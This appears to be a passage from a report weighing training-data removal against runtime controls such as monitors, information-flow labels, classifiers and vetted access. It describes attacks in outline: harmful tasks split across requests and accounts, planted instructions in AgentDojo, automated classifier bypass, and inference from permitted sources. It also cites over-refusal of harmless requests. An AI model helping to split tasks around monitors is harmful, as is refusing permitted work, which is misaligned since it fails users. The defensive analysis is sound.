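With odds like these, a flag is a reason to look more closely or give less specific answers for a while, but a poor reason to close an account.

### Stored requests and wrongly blocked users

A monitor that works across sessions has to store past requests, and many of these will be private, such as questions about illnesses, debts or disputes at work. Liao and colleagues say that a provider would have to settle questions of consent, access, auditing and retention. They present their method as a way to choose cases for review, not as a finished defence.

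If Harrow Tiles deletes requests after 30 days, a snoop can wait between questions, as with the database auditors, but keeping requests for years means a thief or a curious employee could learn much more from them. Brown and colleagues' buffer needs only 30 requests per user, but these are the ones that look worst out of context.

Another problem with searching without regard to accounts is that the monitor may retrieve other people's past requests. If one bookkeeper asks for the March total and a colleague asks for the April total, the monitor may treat the two requests as an attempt to learn Ms Ilves's salary. Liao and colleagues warn that their method can block harmless users in this way. The second bookkeeper would also find it hard to appeal, since she doesn't know about the first request and the provider can't show it to her without disclosing what someone else asked.

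### What providers report

Anthropic has described Clio, a system that groups snippets from millions of conversations so that staff can spot patterns such as coordinated abuse. According to Brown and colleagues, Anthropic published no figures on how well Clio detects abuse, and the system doesn't assess individual users. So Clio could reveal a widespread pattern, but there is no public evidence on whether it would detect one careful person.

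Brown and colleagues cite a February 2025 OpenAI report about people who applied for jobs under false identities. These applicants used language models at each stage of recruitment, for instance to write cover letters and answer interview questions. Thousands of honest applicants make the same requests, so OpenAI could recognise the fraud only by comparing activity across many requests.

The best-known case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 and called the first reported AI-orchestrated one. According to a later revision of Brown and colleagues' paper, the people behind it split multistage intrusions into many requests that each seemed plausible, and kept track of the work across sessions. Anthropic's response included identifying and banning the accounts involved.

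Brown and colleagues take this as evidence that a provider can act on linked activity in practice. The case supports that claim, but Anthropic didn't specify how the group had spread its activity across identities, so we can't tell whether a monitor limited to one account would have been enough. Published cases are also only the ones that somebody noticed, so they don't show how many others providers missed.

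### Requests that one provider can't link

A banned user can open another account, but Brown and colleagues point out that this takes effort, may require a new means of payment, and can leave unusual patterns for the provider to find. A patient attacker might still prevent the provider from linking several accounts.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, examine what a provider could achieve in that case. Suppose one account asks Harrow Tiles's assistant for the March total and another asks for the April total. The accounts might belong to two bookkeepers who never share the answers, or both might belong to one snoop. If the requests, their timing and everything else on record are the same in both scenarios, any monitor that relies on that record must treat the scenarios the same way. It can stop the snoop only by also blocking one of the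 bookkeepers. A more intelligent monitor wouldn't help, because the record doesn't show whether one person receives both answers.

Sun and colleagues prove that a provider can block many attacks with few mistakes by being stricter with new accounts, if honest people who make such requests mostly have established accounts and attackers use new ones. If honest users also arrive through new accounts that look just like the attackers', better protection always means wrongly blocking more people. Even in the first case, the provider loses this advantage once attackers can try again after a block and learn from the result.

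Their experiments support this. They used 91 tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of work, and allowed a monitor to block at most 1 per cent of those requests and 0.5 per cent of unrelated ones. All ten monitoring policies they tested either failed to stop the attacks or blocked too many requests. The harmless requests were deliberately as similar as possible to the attackers', so a provider might do better against careless attackers or in fields where few honest people ask for the same things.

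An agent that divides a task among several other agents creates a similar difficulty within one service, because none of the other agents' conversations contains the whole task. Pramod and colleagues recommend monitoring the agent that assigns the parts, since its record includes all of them. There is no equivalent record when a person divides the task.

A provider is even less able to monitor requests to other companies' services and open-weight models, because it has no record of those requests. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2025) showed that people could produce harmful outputs such as hacking scripts at much higher rates by combining a safe frontier model with a weaker, unsafe one than by using either alone.

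Sun and colleagues conclude that an effective defence needs more than the requests themselves, such as reliable links between identities, a cost for each new identity, or control over how people use the answers. Brown and colleagues likewise suggest stronger identity or payment checks, and mention the rules requiring banks to verify their customers. Such checks would make it harder to hold many accounts with one provider, but they would not limit the use of open-weight models. They would also take anonymity away from everyone with a good reason for it, such as someone asking about an illness or an abusive employer.

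## Information that reaches the model only at run time

The monitors in the previous section check what users ask, but an assistant's answer also depends on text the user never typed, such as documents, search results, the output of other programs, and notes saved from earlier conversations. Developers can't filter this text out of the training data, because much of it doesn't exist yet when they train the model, and some of it, such as a company's calendar or supplier list, is private.

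### Putting removed knowledge back

Text supplied at run time can also restore knowledge that a developer has removed from a model. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) argues that this follows from in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up an idea from its prompt without any change to its weights.

Their example uses animals with simplified definitions. An animal with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat, a big striped cat is a tiger, and a big striped animal that gallops is a zebra. Even if a developer perfectly removes the concept of a tiger from the model, a user can write that a tiger is a big striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again. The developer could also remove the concept of stripes, but then the model would no longer understand zebras.

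A better unlearning method wouldn't help, because even a model that had never read about tigers could learn the definition from the prompt. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter requests and answers. They expect these filters to be imperfect, because whether a request is harmful can depend on its context. They add that a malicious user may learn from a refusal which recipes are worth pursuing.

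The paper makes this argument without experiments. O'Brien and colleagues later found some support for it when their filtered models answered questions about the removed biology using an abstract in the prompt. But restoring knowledge is often harder than the tiger example suggests. One sentence is enough to restore the tiger, and the user has to know that sentence. A long technical procedure has many details, and someone who can paste in all of them has little left to learn from the model. Removal therefore still hinders people who don't know what to supply, though much less if the model has a search tool that can find the missing text.

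### An unannounced merger

Supplied text can also lead to a conclusion that nobody has ever written down. Suppose Harrow Tiles is secretly planning to merge with Castell, a rival based in Porto. The directors have labelled the merger papers "restricted", and the office assistant can't open them. But any employee may ask the assistant about three other sources, which the firm labels "internal":

| Source | What it shows | Label |
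|---|---|---|
| Travel calendar | The chief executive and the finance director have flown to Porto four times since May | Internal |
| Supplier list | The firm added a law firm that specialises in mergers in June | Internal |
| Meeting titles | "Combined pension scheme, first draft" in July | Internal |

An employee asks why the directors have been so busy. The assistant reads all three sources, combines them with a fact from its training, that Castell is in Porto, and replies that a merger looks likely. The employee could have compared the same sources by hand, but few people would think to. The assistant does it in seconds for anyone who asks a vague question.

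*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes the same risk for a business agent that combines records, tickets, messages and changes to software, and notes that limiting each tool's permissions separately doesn't prevent that risk.

The simplest control is to check the user's permissions whenever the assistant retrieves something. Microsoft 365 Copilot, for example, retrieves only what the user's own permissions allow, according to *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026). At Harrow Tiles, such a check would keep the merger papers out of the prompt.

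These checks can fail because of ordinary software errors. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) describes a commercial platform that was supposed to confine each session to one workspace. When the software failed to link a session to its workspace, it silently gave the user a wider scope instead of refusing the request. The engineers fixed this by making the request fail. But even a check that never failed would let the assistant read all three of Harrow Tiles's internal sources, because the employee is allowed to read them.

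### Why the highest label is too low

Information-flow control goes further than a permission check. It attaches a label to each piece of data and carries the label over to anything derived from it. The labels form a lattice, like the one in the military model, in which any two labels have a join. The join, written ⊔, is the lowest label that is at least as high as both. Anything derived from several sources gets the join of their labels, so a summary of one internal and one restricted document is restricted. For the merger, the rule gives

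internal ⊔ internal ⊔ internal = internal

and the assistant may tell any employee. Adding more levels to the lattice wouldn't help, because the join of three identical labels is always that same label.

Labels can also list who may read something. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, so only B and C may read anything derived from both. Combining sources with different readers therefore narrows access. But if all 40 employees may read each of Harrow Tiles's three sources, all 40 may also read the conclusion.

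The same rule is often too strict in other cases. Nobody can tell precisely which parts of a prompt affected an answer, so for now, according to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), the only option is to assume that the answer inherits the labels of all the inputs. If a director's AI assistant opens a restricted memo while looking for the canteen's opening hours, its answer about the canteen becomes restricted too. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) warns that the label on an agent's whole conversation can quickly become too restrictive in this way.

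Some researchers want to measure how much information flows from inputs to outputs instead of assuming that every input influenced the output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) proposes soft labels that record how much information an output carries about each labelled input. *GIF* (2026) estimates how much each labelled token influenced the output, and a threshold or a second language model then determines whether to release it. Either method could allow the canteen answer to be released, but neither would block the merger answer, because even a perfect measurement would show that it depends only on three internal sources.

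### FIDES and its successors

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES, an agent that enforces such labels. Its labels record how confidential each piece of data is and whether it comes from a trusted source.

A language model called the planner decides which tool to use next. If a tool returns data with a stricter label than the conversation has so far, FIDES stores the data in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without reading it. To get information about the contents, it can query a separate model that has no tools, and it can restrict that model's output to a fixed set of options such as yes or no. The label records this restriction, so a policy can be less strict about a yes or no than about free text. Before each use of a tool, ordinary software checks the labels against the policy. For example, a policy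 can require that an email go only to people who are allowed to read everything in it.

The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with planted instructions meant to hijack the agent. These attacks succeeded 152 times against a basic agent without policy checks. The researchers counted no successful attacks against FIDES with the checks on.

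This protection made the agent less useful. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the planner and no attacks, FIDES completed an average of 50 per cent of the tasks across the four settings. A basic agent completed 42 per cent with the same kind of checks and 84 per cent without any checks. FIDES did better with o1, a stronger reasoning model, and more recent models might reduce the loss of usefulness further.

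AgentDojo tests planted instructions, so the results don't show how FIDES would handle the merger. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) also points out that FIDES's confidentiality guarantee covers only the direct movement of data, not what an agent's choices reveal. If the assistant books a room for the lawyers only when the directors have approved the merger, the booking reveals the vote, even though the assistant copied no restricted text. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would mean forbidding almost any visible action after the agent has used a tool that can read secrets.

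The FIDES paper also mentions an extension that matters more for aggregation. FIDES's policies apply to the agent's latest action, but the software could keep the whole labelled history and check any rule against it. Two later designs move in this direction. *SPA* (2026) is for agents that continue from one request to the next. It checks every plan against a flow policy before carrying it out, though it still combines labels by their join. *APPA* (2026) adds a log of events that software can extend but not rewrite, and shares the log across a tree of related runs.

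### Rules about sets of sources

A rule that catches the merger has to apply to the combination. Let S be the set of sources behind an answer. The firm writes a list of forbidden sets, and the software blocks the answer if S contains every member of any set F on the list:

block if F ⊆ S for some forbidden set F

Harrow Tiles could let the assistant combine any two of the travel calendar, the supplier list and the meeting titles, but not all three. As with the Chinese Wall, each access decision depends on what the assistant has already read. Saved notes have to count too, because an assistant that reads the calendar on Monday and saves a note about the trips to Porto can use that information on Friday without opening the calendar again.

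*Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) applies a rule of this kind to permissions. Its filter stops an agent from simultaneously having access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send messages outside the company. That set is easy to choose because it is dangerous whatever the data are, whereas the merger set is sensitive only because of what the directors are doing this year.

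Tallam, who works at the AI company Kamiwaza, argues that every multi-agent system needs a way to state and enforce limits on combining information before it returns a result, but she calls the general problem unsolved. Nobody has a formal description of how a language model combines its sources, and an agent may find sources nobody thought to list.

The number of combinations is also a problem. A firm with 30 sources has 4,060 possible sets of three, and one with 1,000 sources has about 166 million. A rule about whole sources would block innocent work too. An office manager arranging lunch for the directors may need their travel dates, a caterer from the supplier list and the title of the meeting. Harrow Tiles could narrow the rule to directors' trips, legal advisers and meetings about pensions, but anyone who read the narrower rule could guess its purpose. If the assistant began to refuse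 such questions in May, employees would also learn that something had started in May. The firm would therefore have to apply the rule even when it was not planning a merger, for the same reason that a simulatable auditor refuses some harmless queries.

In *Deny Without Disabling*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) split protected records among cooperating agents so that no message contained a complete record. Another agent then combined the pieces and proposed sending the record to someone who wasn't allowed to have it. A checker that read each piece separately let 413 of 480 such actions through, while one that read all the pieces together let none through. In a matching set of runs, the agents completed 459 of 480 permitted uses with either checker.

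The comparison is clean, but the task was much easier than the merger case. The checker had the protected records and only had to recognise one in pieces, such as the access code 1234 sent as "12" by one agent and "34" by another. None of Harrow Tiles's sources contains a piece of the sentence "we are merging with Castell", so a checker would have to infer the merger. It would also need information about the merger beforehand to recognise that conclusion as protected.

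Even known records became harder to recognise when the researchers spread them across more agents. With 15 agents each contributing a piece, the checker failed to connect the pieces in 19 of 168 cases, although it had all of them. The system allowed an action if the checker couldn't tell which record it involved. Blocking all such actions would have been safer but would also have stopped permitted uses.

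### Checking a plan before anyone carries it out

In many agent systems, one model, the orchestrator, divides a request into steps and gives each step to a different agent. A check at this point can cover the whole plan before any agent has read anything. *Safe and Policy-Compliant Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI* (2026) describes a policy check that approves or rejects all the proposed actions together, so it can enforce rules that only a combination of actions can break, such as a rule that different people must request and approve a payment.

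In *Semantic Intent Fragmentation*, a paper for a 2026 symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), Ahad, Hossain and colleagues studied what happens without such a check. They wrote 14 scenarios in finance, information security and human resources, and used a language model to write a routine-sounding request for each. An orchestrator then turned each request into a three-step plan. The two safety classifiers that decided whether a step passed approved all 42 steps, but ten of the 14 plans broke company policy by the researchers' criteria. One broke a rule against combining each employee's salary, performance ratings and disciplinary records.

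Even a random sample of only fourteen requests would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 42 to 92 per cent. The researchers chose the scenarios to show the problem, so the figure is weak evidence of how often ordinary requests lead to such plans. Language models played the agents, and the test involved no real company system.

Ahad and colleagues report that their plan-level defence caught all ten violations. It combines a language model that reads the whole plan with fixed rules about where data may go. But a plan counted as a violation only if that same model had judged it unsafe, so the perfect score follows from the definition. The fixed rules, which are a more independent test, flagged nine of the ten violations and none of the eight harmless comparison plans. Eight plans are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because a check that wrongly flagged a quarter of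 harmless plans would still have about a 10 per cent chance of clearing all eight.

The study also doesn't show that the violations were undetectable in individual steps. Another classifier, which didn't decide whether steps passed, flagged 16 of the 42 steps, though it also flagged 7 of 24 harmless ones. A general language model asked to look for violations within single steps found some in all 14 plans. A better check of each step might have caught many of the violations. Only three of the scenarios involved joining personnel data, and most of the others involved fetching too much data or sending it to the wrong place.

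Checking plans still seems worthwhile, since one check takes little compute and happens before any data have moved. It would show that Harrow Tiles's assistant was about to combine the calendar, the supplier list and the meeting titles. But a plan doesn't include the contents of the sources, so the check wouldn't reveal that the new supplier was a firm of merger lawyers. Harrow Tiles would also need to check the finished answer.

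### Mixing models that know different secrets

A company can also fine-tune a model on its own documents so that the model learns the company's vocabulary and style. The documents' contents then end up in the weights, where a permission check can't separate them. Training one model per access level would keep each level's secrets separate, but each model would have little text to learn from.

Segal, Shabtai and Elovici (2025), in *DOMBA*, propose a compromise that uses two submodels. The company divides its access levels into two groups that share no secrets and trains one submodel on each group. When the system writes an answer, it compares the two submodels' probabilities for every possible next token and favours only the tokens to which both give a high probability.

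Suppose a sentence begins "Harrow Tiles will merge with". The submodel trained on the directors' papers gives "Castell" a probability of 0.6, and the other gives it 0.001. Averaging the two would give about 0.3, which would often reveal the secret. Using the smaller value would make that rare. A user cleared for the directors' papers gets a version in which the second submodel has had extra training on those papers, so both submodels give "Castell" a high probability.

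The actual calculation divides each probability by the geometric mean of that submodel's probabilities for all tokens. Call the result r₁(t) for the first submodel, r₂(t) for the second and r(t) for the combined model. The combined model takes the smaller of r₁(t) and r₂(t), then rescales the values so that the probabilities add up to 1. Segal and colleagues prove that, for every token t,

r(t) ≤ √D · min(r₁(t), r₂(t))

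where D is the factor by which the two submodels typically disagree about a token. If they typically disagree by a factor of 4, the combined model can make a secret word at most twice as prominent as the submodel that doesn't know the secret. The researchers also prove that no other way of combining two models can guarantee a better limit.

The DOMBA paper tests its method on film reviews and recipes, treating each film or type of dish as an access level. An attacker used the model's probabilities to try to tell secret ingredients and cast names from ordinary ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the attack scored 0.81 for recipes and 0.83 for films against a model trained on everything, but only 0.54 and 0.62 against DOMBA. DOMBA predicted new recipes almost as well as the unprotected model, and much better than separate models for each type of dish.

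The researchers chose a 2018 OpenAI model with 117 million parameters as the base model, partly because it had little information about recent films. The mathematics doesn't depend on the size of the model, but it requires that the two groups of documents share no secrets. Segal and colleagues suspect that most organisations can divide their documents this way. A merger is a hard case, because the finance, legal and personnel departments all write about it. If their documents are in different groups, both submodels learn the secret.

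DOMBA also doesn't stop inference from permitted sources. All employees may read the calendar, the supplier list and the meeting titles, so both submodels in the version for employees would contain this information and could produce the same conclusion. If the text is in the prompt, both submodels have access to it. Segal and colleagues see permission-checked retrieval as a complement to their method.

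### Guessing private traits

In the merger example, the firm knows what it wants to protect and which sources point to it. Guesses about people are harder to control. Suppose an anonymous comment in Harrow Tiles's staff survey complains that when the writer started this spring, nobody in the design department showed them where the glazes were. The writer adds that they haven't been so lost since they queued for the first Star Wars film as a teenager. That film came out in 1977, so the writer is probably in their sixties. Everyone knows that Ms Ilves joined the design department in April. The assistant can therefore attribute the complaint to her and estimate her age, although the comment gives neither her name nor her age.

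The model contains no facts about Ms Ilves to remove, because it had no information about her before it processed the comment. The supporting facts in its weights are the date of a famous film and the usual ages of teenagers. A developer who deleted the date would leave many other clues to people's ages, such as old prices, slang and the names of school exams. Interpreting such clues is a large part of understanding what people write.

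The other controls don't fit well either. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) applies information-flow labels to one person's records, with steps for checking who owns a record, asking for consent and approving a release. This could protect Ms Ilves's date of birth in a personnel file. But she wrote the survey comment for the managers to read, and the model can estimate her age from it without the file. If the firm labelled every comment as sensitive, any summary of the survey would be sensitive too. A rule about sets of sources would also miss the estimate, because the model needs only a single comment and its general knowledge to make it.

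Agents with tools can collect such clues themselves. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* gives the example of a personal assistant that combines a calendar, locations, emails and contacts, and infers relationships that aren't stated in any of them. According to Tallam, Li showed in 2026 that agents with web search could link anonymised interviews to specific people through a series of searches that each looked harmless. Tallam does not report how often this succeeded. Ahad and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal on the related risk that someone could question several agents and combine their answers.

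An assistant with memory could keep a guess after the text behind it is gone. If the assistant saves a note that Ms Ilves is in her sixties, it can use the note months later, after the firm has deleted the survey. Someone reading the note wouldn't know that it began as a guess unless the software had also stored its source.

The remaining options are to change the text before the model reads it or to restrict what the model may say. Harrow Tiles could replace "this spring" with "recently" and cut the remark about the film, but it would first have to recognise them as clues. It could also instruct the assistant not to guess the identity, age or health of anyone who writes to it. That instruction would block some honest requests, such as a historian asking roughly how old the writer of an unsigned letter was, and it wouldn't stop a manager from pasting the comment into an open-weight model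 at home.

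## Which cases removal can settle and which need runtime controls

Deleting facts from the model would not have stopped Harrow Tiles's assistant from guessing Ms Ilves's age, but removal does work for some conclusions. A developer can find out which by answering five questions in order:

1. Can the developer name the harmful conclusion before training the model?
2. Can the developer find the facts that support it?
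3. Can people do their legitimate work without those facts?
4. Will the facts stay out of prompts, search results and other tools?
5. Would the conclusion be harmful no matter who asked for it?

Removal is enough only if the developer knows which conclusion to prevent, can find the facts that reveal it, and can keep those facts out of prompts, and if nobody has a good reason to use the facts or know the conclusion. Suppose Harrow Tiles is about to train a model on its old files and wants to keep a retired painter's illness private. The files never name the illness, but one letter says that he spent every Thursday at a clinic that treats only one condition. The firm can find the letter and leave it out of the training data. Nobody needs the letter for work, so the firm can also shred it, and then it can't turn up in a prompt. Removal is enough here because nobody at the firm has a good reason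 to know about the illness either.

Removal can't settle the case of Jonas's work for the Aurelia, so Harrow Tiles needs runtime controls. The firm can name that conclusion and find the facts behind it, but the drivers need to know which client each project is for, so the project list will be in the prompt whenever the assistant plans deliveries. The workshop manager is also entitled to know where Jonas works.

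The order of the five questions matters because a developer has to choose a conclusion before looking for the facts that support it, and find those facts before estimating what the model would lose without them. The developer will rarely be certain of any answer. If it is 90 per cent sure of each yes, and the answers are independent, the chance that all five are right is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. Removal can also fail, because a little fine-tuning often brings back unlearned facts.

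### The cases that removal leaves

Every "no" means there is a residual case, a harmful combination that remains possible after removal. The table starts with the only kind of case that removal can settle.

| Case | What removal achieves | Control that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Rare specialised knowledge | Settles the case if the facts also stay out of prompts | Data filtering before training |
| Widely taught supporting facts | Damages useful subjects | Limits on answers about the named conclusion, and a monitor that reads earlier requests |
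| Documents that a user or tool supplies | Nothing, because the facts arrive after training | Permission checks, rules about sets of sources, and a check of the finished answer |
| Knowledge that approved users need | Takes it away from them too | A restricted version for the public and a fuller one for vetted users |
| Combinations discovered after training | Comes too late for the current model | An updated classifier now, and a new filter for the next model |
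| General reasoning ability | Very little, because there is no list of facts to remove | Monitoring and restricted access |

General reasoning ability is the hardest of these. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that Anthropic did not deliberately train the model on cybersecurity tasks, and that its skill at them probably comes from general improvement. In one test, models had to turn known faults in Firefox into working attacks, with the browser's outer defences removed. Opus 5 succeeded in 131 of 250 attempts, compared with 22 for its predecessor, Opus 4.8.

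This doesn't prove that filtering would fail for cybersecurity, because not training a model on security tasks is different from removing security texts from its data, and Anthropic doesn't claim to have removed them. But attacking a program relies heavily on understanding how programs work, and customers need the model to have that same understanding. A filter that removed enough text to prevent attacks would probably make the model a poor programmer.

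It is also common to discover only later that a seemingly harmless fact can help reveal something harmful. The merger lawyers on Harrow Tiles's supplier list became a clue only when the directors began secret talks. A new scientific paper could show that two facts a model learned a year ago are dangerous together.

### What each kind of control costs

Design-time controls are usually harder to undo than runtime controls. According to *Position* (2026), which warns that censors could use AI safety tools, changing a pretraining filter requires access to the training pipeline, a great deal of computing and considerable expertise, while changing a runtime control requires access to the running system but often little computing or expertise.

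A company can also fail to apply a runtime control. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for eleven months. The number of chats doesn't show that anyone misused them, but filtering the training data would have protected every chat.

Attacks on runtime controls are also getting faster. An October 2026 update to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* describes an automated system that attacks the company's biological-weapons classifiers. Anthropic compared it with people who had tried to beat the same classifiers for a reward, using eight questions and three generations of classifiers. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the human contests took weeks or months. Anthropic has yet to publish the details, and the scores don't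 show how much dangerous help either side obtained. The system lets Anthropic find weaknesses first, but attackers could build something similar.

Runtime controls make a model slightly less useful to ordinary users on average, but much less useful in a few subjects. When a classifier blocks a request to Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model for general use, a weaker model answers instead. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes an early Anthropic figure that more than 95 per cent of sessions had no such switch. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports a test of scientific work on which a version with fewer restrictions scored 75.3 per cent and the public version scored 74.6 per cent.

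Virologists and toxicologists get much less from the public version. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reported in August that Fable 5 still routed such work to the weaker model and was not yet usable for professional research or drug development. Filtering can limit specialists just as much, since it removes knowledge of the subject for every user.

Developers can correct runtime controls much faster. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company released the model with a very broad biology classifier, then spent several weeks rewriting its rules to allow more harmless uses. Waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

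Removing a subject that a filter missed can require retraining the model. Reflection spent 21.9 days pretraining Beam on 6,144 processors, or about 3.2 million processor-hours, and another four weeks on its main reinforcement learning run. Restoring a filtered subject is easier, because Rathi and Radford found that most of the benefit of filtering comes early in training. A developer could therefore add the missing material later at reasonable cost, though this would still be expensive for an outsider.

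Removal is better for privacy than monitoring across sessions because it doesn't require anyone to store users' requests. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the company began keeping requests for 30 days when it released Fable 5, so it could connect them across time and accounts. Many firms in regulated industries found this hard to accept.

Anthropic offered these firms a system that keeps the records in the customer's own storage. Alerts go to the customer, and nobody at Anthropic reads them, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. The system could catch an employee who misuses one firm's account, but it seems less suited to catching someone who splits the requests between two firms, since neither firm has the other's records.

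CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that OpenAI has announced a system for monitoring without keeping customers' prompts and outputs. Unless such a system keeps some trace of earlier requests, it can't connect a question about the March payroll with one about April.

Outsiders find both kinds of control hard to audit. They can question a filtered model to see what it knows, but they can't check the filter unless the developer publishes it. They can test a classifier by trying to get past it, but can't see which accounts the provider reviewed or what it missed. Publishing more would help attackers as well as auditors, which is one reason Anthropic gives for redacting parts of its roadmap.

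An independent assessor with confidential access could avoid this problem. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* calls for one because Anthropic's judgement about chemical and biological risks relies largely on subjective evidence. Anthropic had given outside reviewers a near-final version of the model to assess other risks, but disclosed no such review for chemical and biological risks.

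### Models with open weights

A developer can't enforce runtime controls on other people's copies of an open-weight model. It also can't recall those copies if someone discovers a new dangerous combination, a point that O'Brien and colleagues quote from the International AI Safety Report. The developer therefore has to rely on removal before release. If removal isn't enough, the remaining option is to withhold the weights.

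Developers of biological models have relied on removal. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the developers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. The training data for ESM3-open leave out a large set of viral proteins. These models learn from biological sequences, which a developer can sort by organism, whereas a textbook that mixes harmless and hazardous facts is harder to divide.

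Reflection disclosed no filtering aimed at biological weapons for Beam. It instead defends the release by comparing Beam with open models that people can already download, and concludes that Beam adds no material risk. Beam ranked eighth of 13 models on two biology tests, so anyone looking for help with biology already had better choices.

This is a reasonable argument for a single release but a weaker one for a general rule. If every developer may release a model slightly better than the best one available, ten improvements of 3 per cent compound to 34 per cent, although none of them looked important. Developers would also need a fixed limit on what any open model may be able to do.

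Training an open model to refuse harmful requests can also make it refuse harmless ones. In Reflection's safety test, Beam refused or redirected 88.9 per cent of harmful requests but complied with only 81.5 per cent of harmless ones. Honest users have to put up with the unnecessary refusals, while a malicious user with some skill can remove the model's refusals altogether.

### How developers combine the two

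Anthropic's recent releases rely mainly on runtime controls. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as having identical weights but different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but only people and organisations vetted by Anthropic get direct access to Mythos, which has looser restrictions in biology and cybersecurity.

According to Anthropic, the safeguards for Opus 5 first check cybersecurity requests with a probe, a small program that examines the model's internal activity while it works. The probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a separate language model, and the results from both determine whether to block the conversation. Anthropic allows Opus 5 to look for faults in source code because this helps customers make their own programs safer, but blocks the same search in finished programs because attackers use that more often.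 Security professionals can apply for exemptions.

For biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic also pays people who find ways round its safeguards, gathers intelligence about threats, responds rapidly to new attacks and protects the model weights against theft. It had already listed most of these measures in a safeguards report of May 2025: classifiers, after-the-fact monitoring, access controls, rewards, intelligence and rapid response.

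OpenAI also offers selected institutions a less restricted service through its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, after checking their governance, safety and security. It acknowledges that its standard safeguards can significantly hinder some researchers doing beneficial work. OpenAI has a similar arrangement for its models with strong cybersecurity skills, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

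Vetting brings back the insider threat, which the database researchers treated as the main one. The developer also has to check identities outside the conversation, because Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorisation it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5. Outside testers can also cause problems. After incidents in their systems, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of best practices (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*).

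The exemptions can also be riskier in combination. Anthropic normally keeps Mythos requests for 30 days, but it lets some vetted security customers keep an earlier arrangement under which it stores nothing. These customers have some of the fewest restrictions and no stored history that a monitor could use to connect their requests. Anthropic intends this arrangement to last only until it can offer records kept in the customer's own storage.

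Developers say much less about what they remove before training. Anthropic's descriptions of the data for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 mention cleaning and filtering methods, "including deduplication and classification". Its *Transparency Hub* is equally general about Claude Sonnet 5.5. A classifier could be removing weapons research, badly written pages or both, so these descriptions don't show whether Anthropic filtered out any hazardous knowledge.

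### What official guidance asks for

The clearest official rule on combining information is still the US classification rule, which lets officials classify a compilation for what it reveals as a whole. That rule covers government information, not a company's chatbot.

Anthropic names two sets of rules for AI models that apply to it: the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. Its compliance framework for them sets out how it assesses and reduces systemic risks in each main category. Anthropic doesn't mention combined requests when it describes the framework, so the description gives no reason to think that either set of rules requires a provider to look for them, though a general duty to reduce a risk could include them.

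Anthropic says that stopping sophisticated misuse takes more than blocking single outputs and can require investigating patterns across many users. By January 2027, it aims to have a system that does this with little or no human involvement, starting with possible cyberattacks on some of its products. The goal is voluntary, and Anthropic says its roadmap may change.

An official requirement would be more useful if regulators could test whether developers meet it. They could ask a developer to report how often its safeguards stop a harmful task split into separate requests, first within one conversation, then across several conversations, and then across several accounts. The developer would also have to report how many harmless users it blocked, since blocking everyone would otherwise give a perfect score.

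### The case for removing as much as possible

An attacker needs to get past a runtime control only once. If a classifier stops 99.9 per cent of attempts and its failures are independent, someone who tries 1,000 times has a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once. An automated attack can easily make 1,000 attempts. Anthropic says it can't assure any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

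Removal limits what an attacker gains by getting past a model's safeguards. If the model never learned a rare procedure, the attacker gets a guess at best. This protection still holds if someone steals the weights, and it doesn't depend on linking accounts or seeing what people ask other companies' models.

Rathi and Radford accept that filtering is hard to get right for knowledge with both good and bad uses, but they still consider it the safer option while safeguards added after pretraining remain weak. On this view, a filter that removes too much is tolerable because the developer can later teach the missing subject to a version for trusted users.

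This argument's main weakness is that it holds less well for common knowledge than for knowledge that is already rare. Filtering has worked well against specialised biology, but developers can't filter out widely taught premises as easily, and nobody has shown that removing them from a trained model lasts.

### The case for keeping the knowledge and controlling access

People who protect a hospital's computers need to find the same faults that attackers look for. If developers remove that skill from their best models, attackers can turn to open models or less careful companies, while law-abiding defenders are left with weaker tools. Vaccine researchers would face a similar problem if developers removed knowledge of virology.

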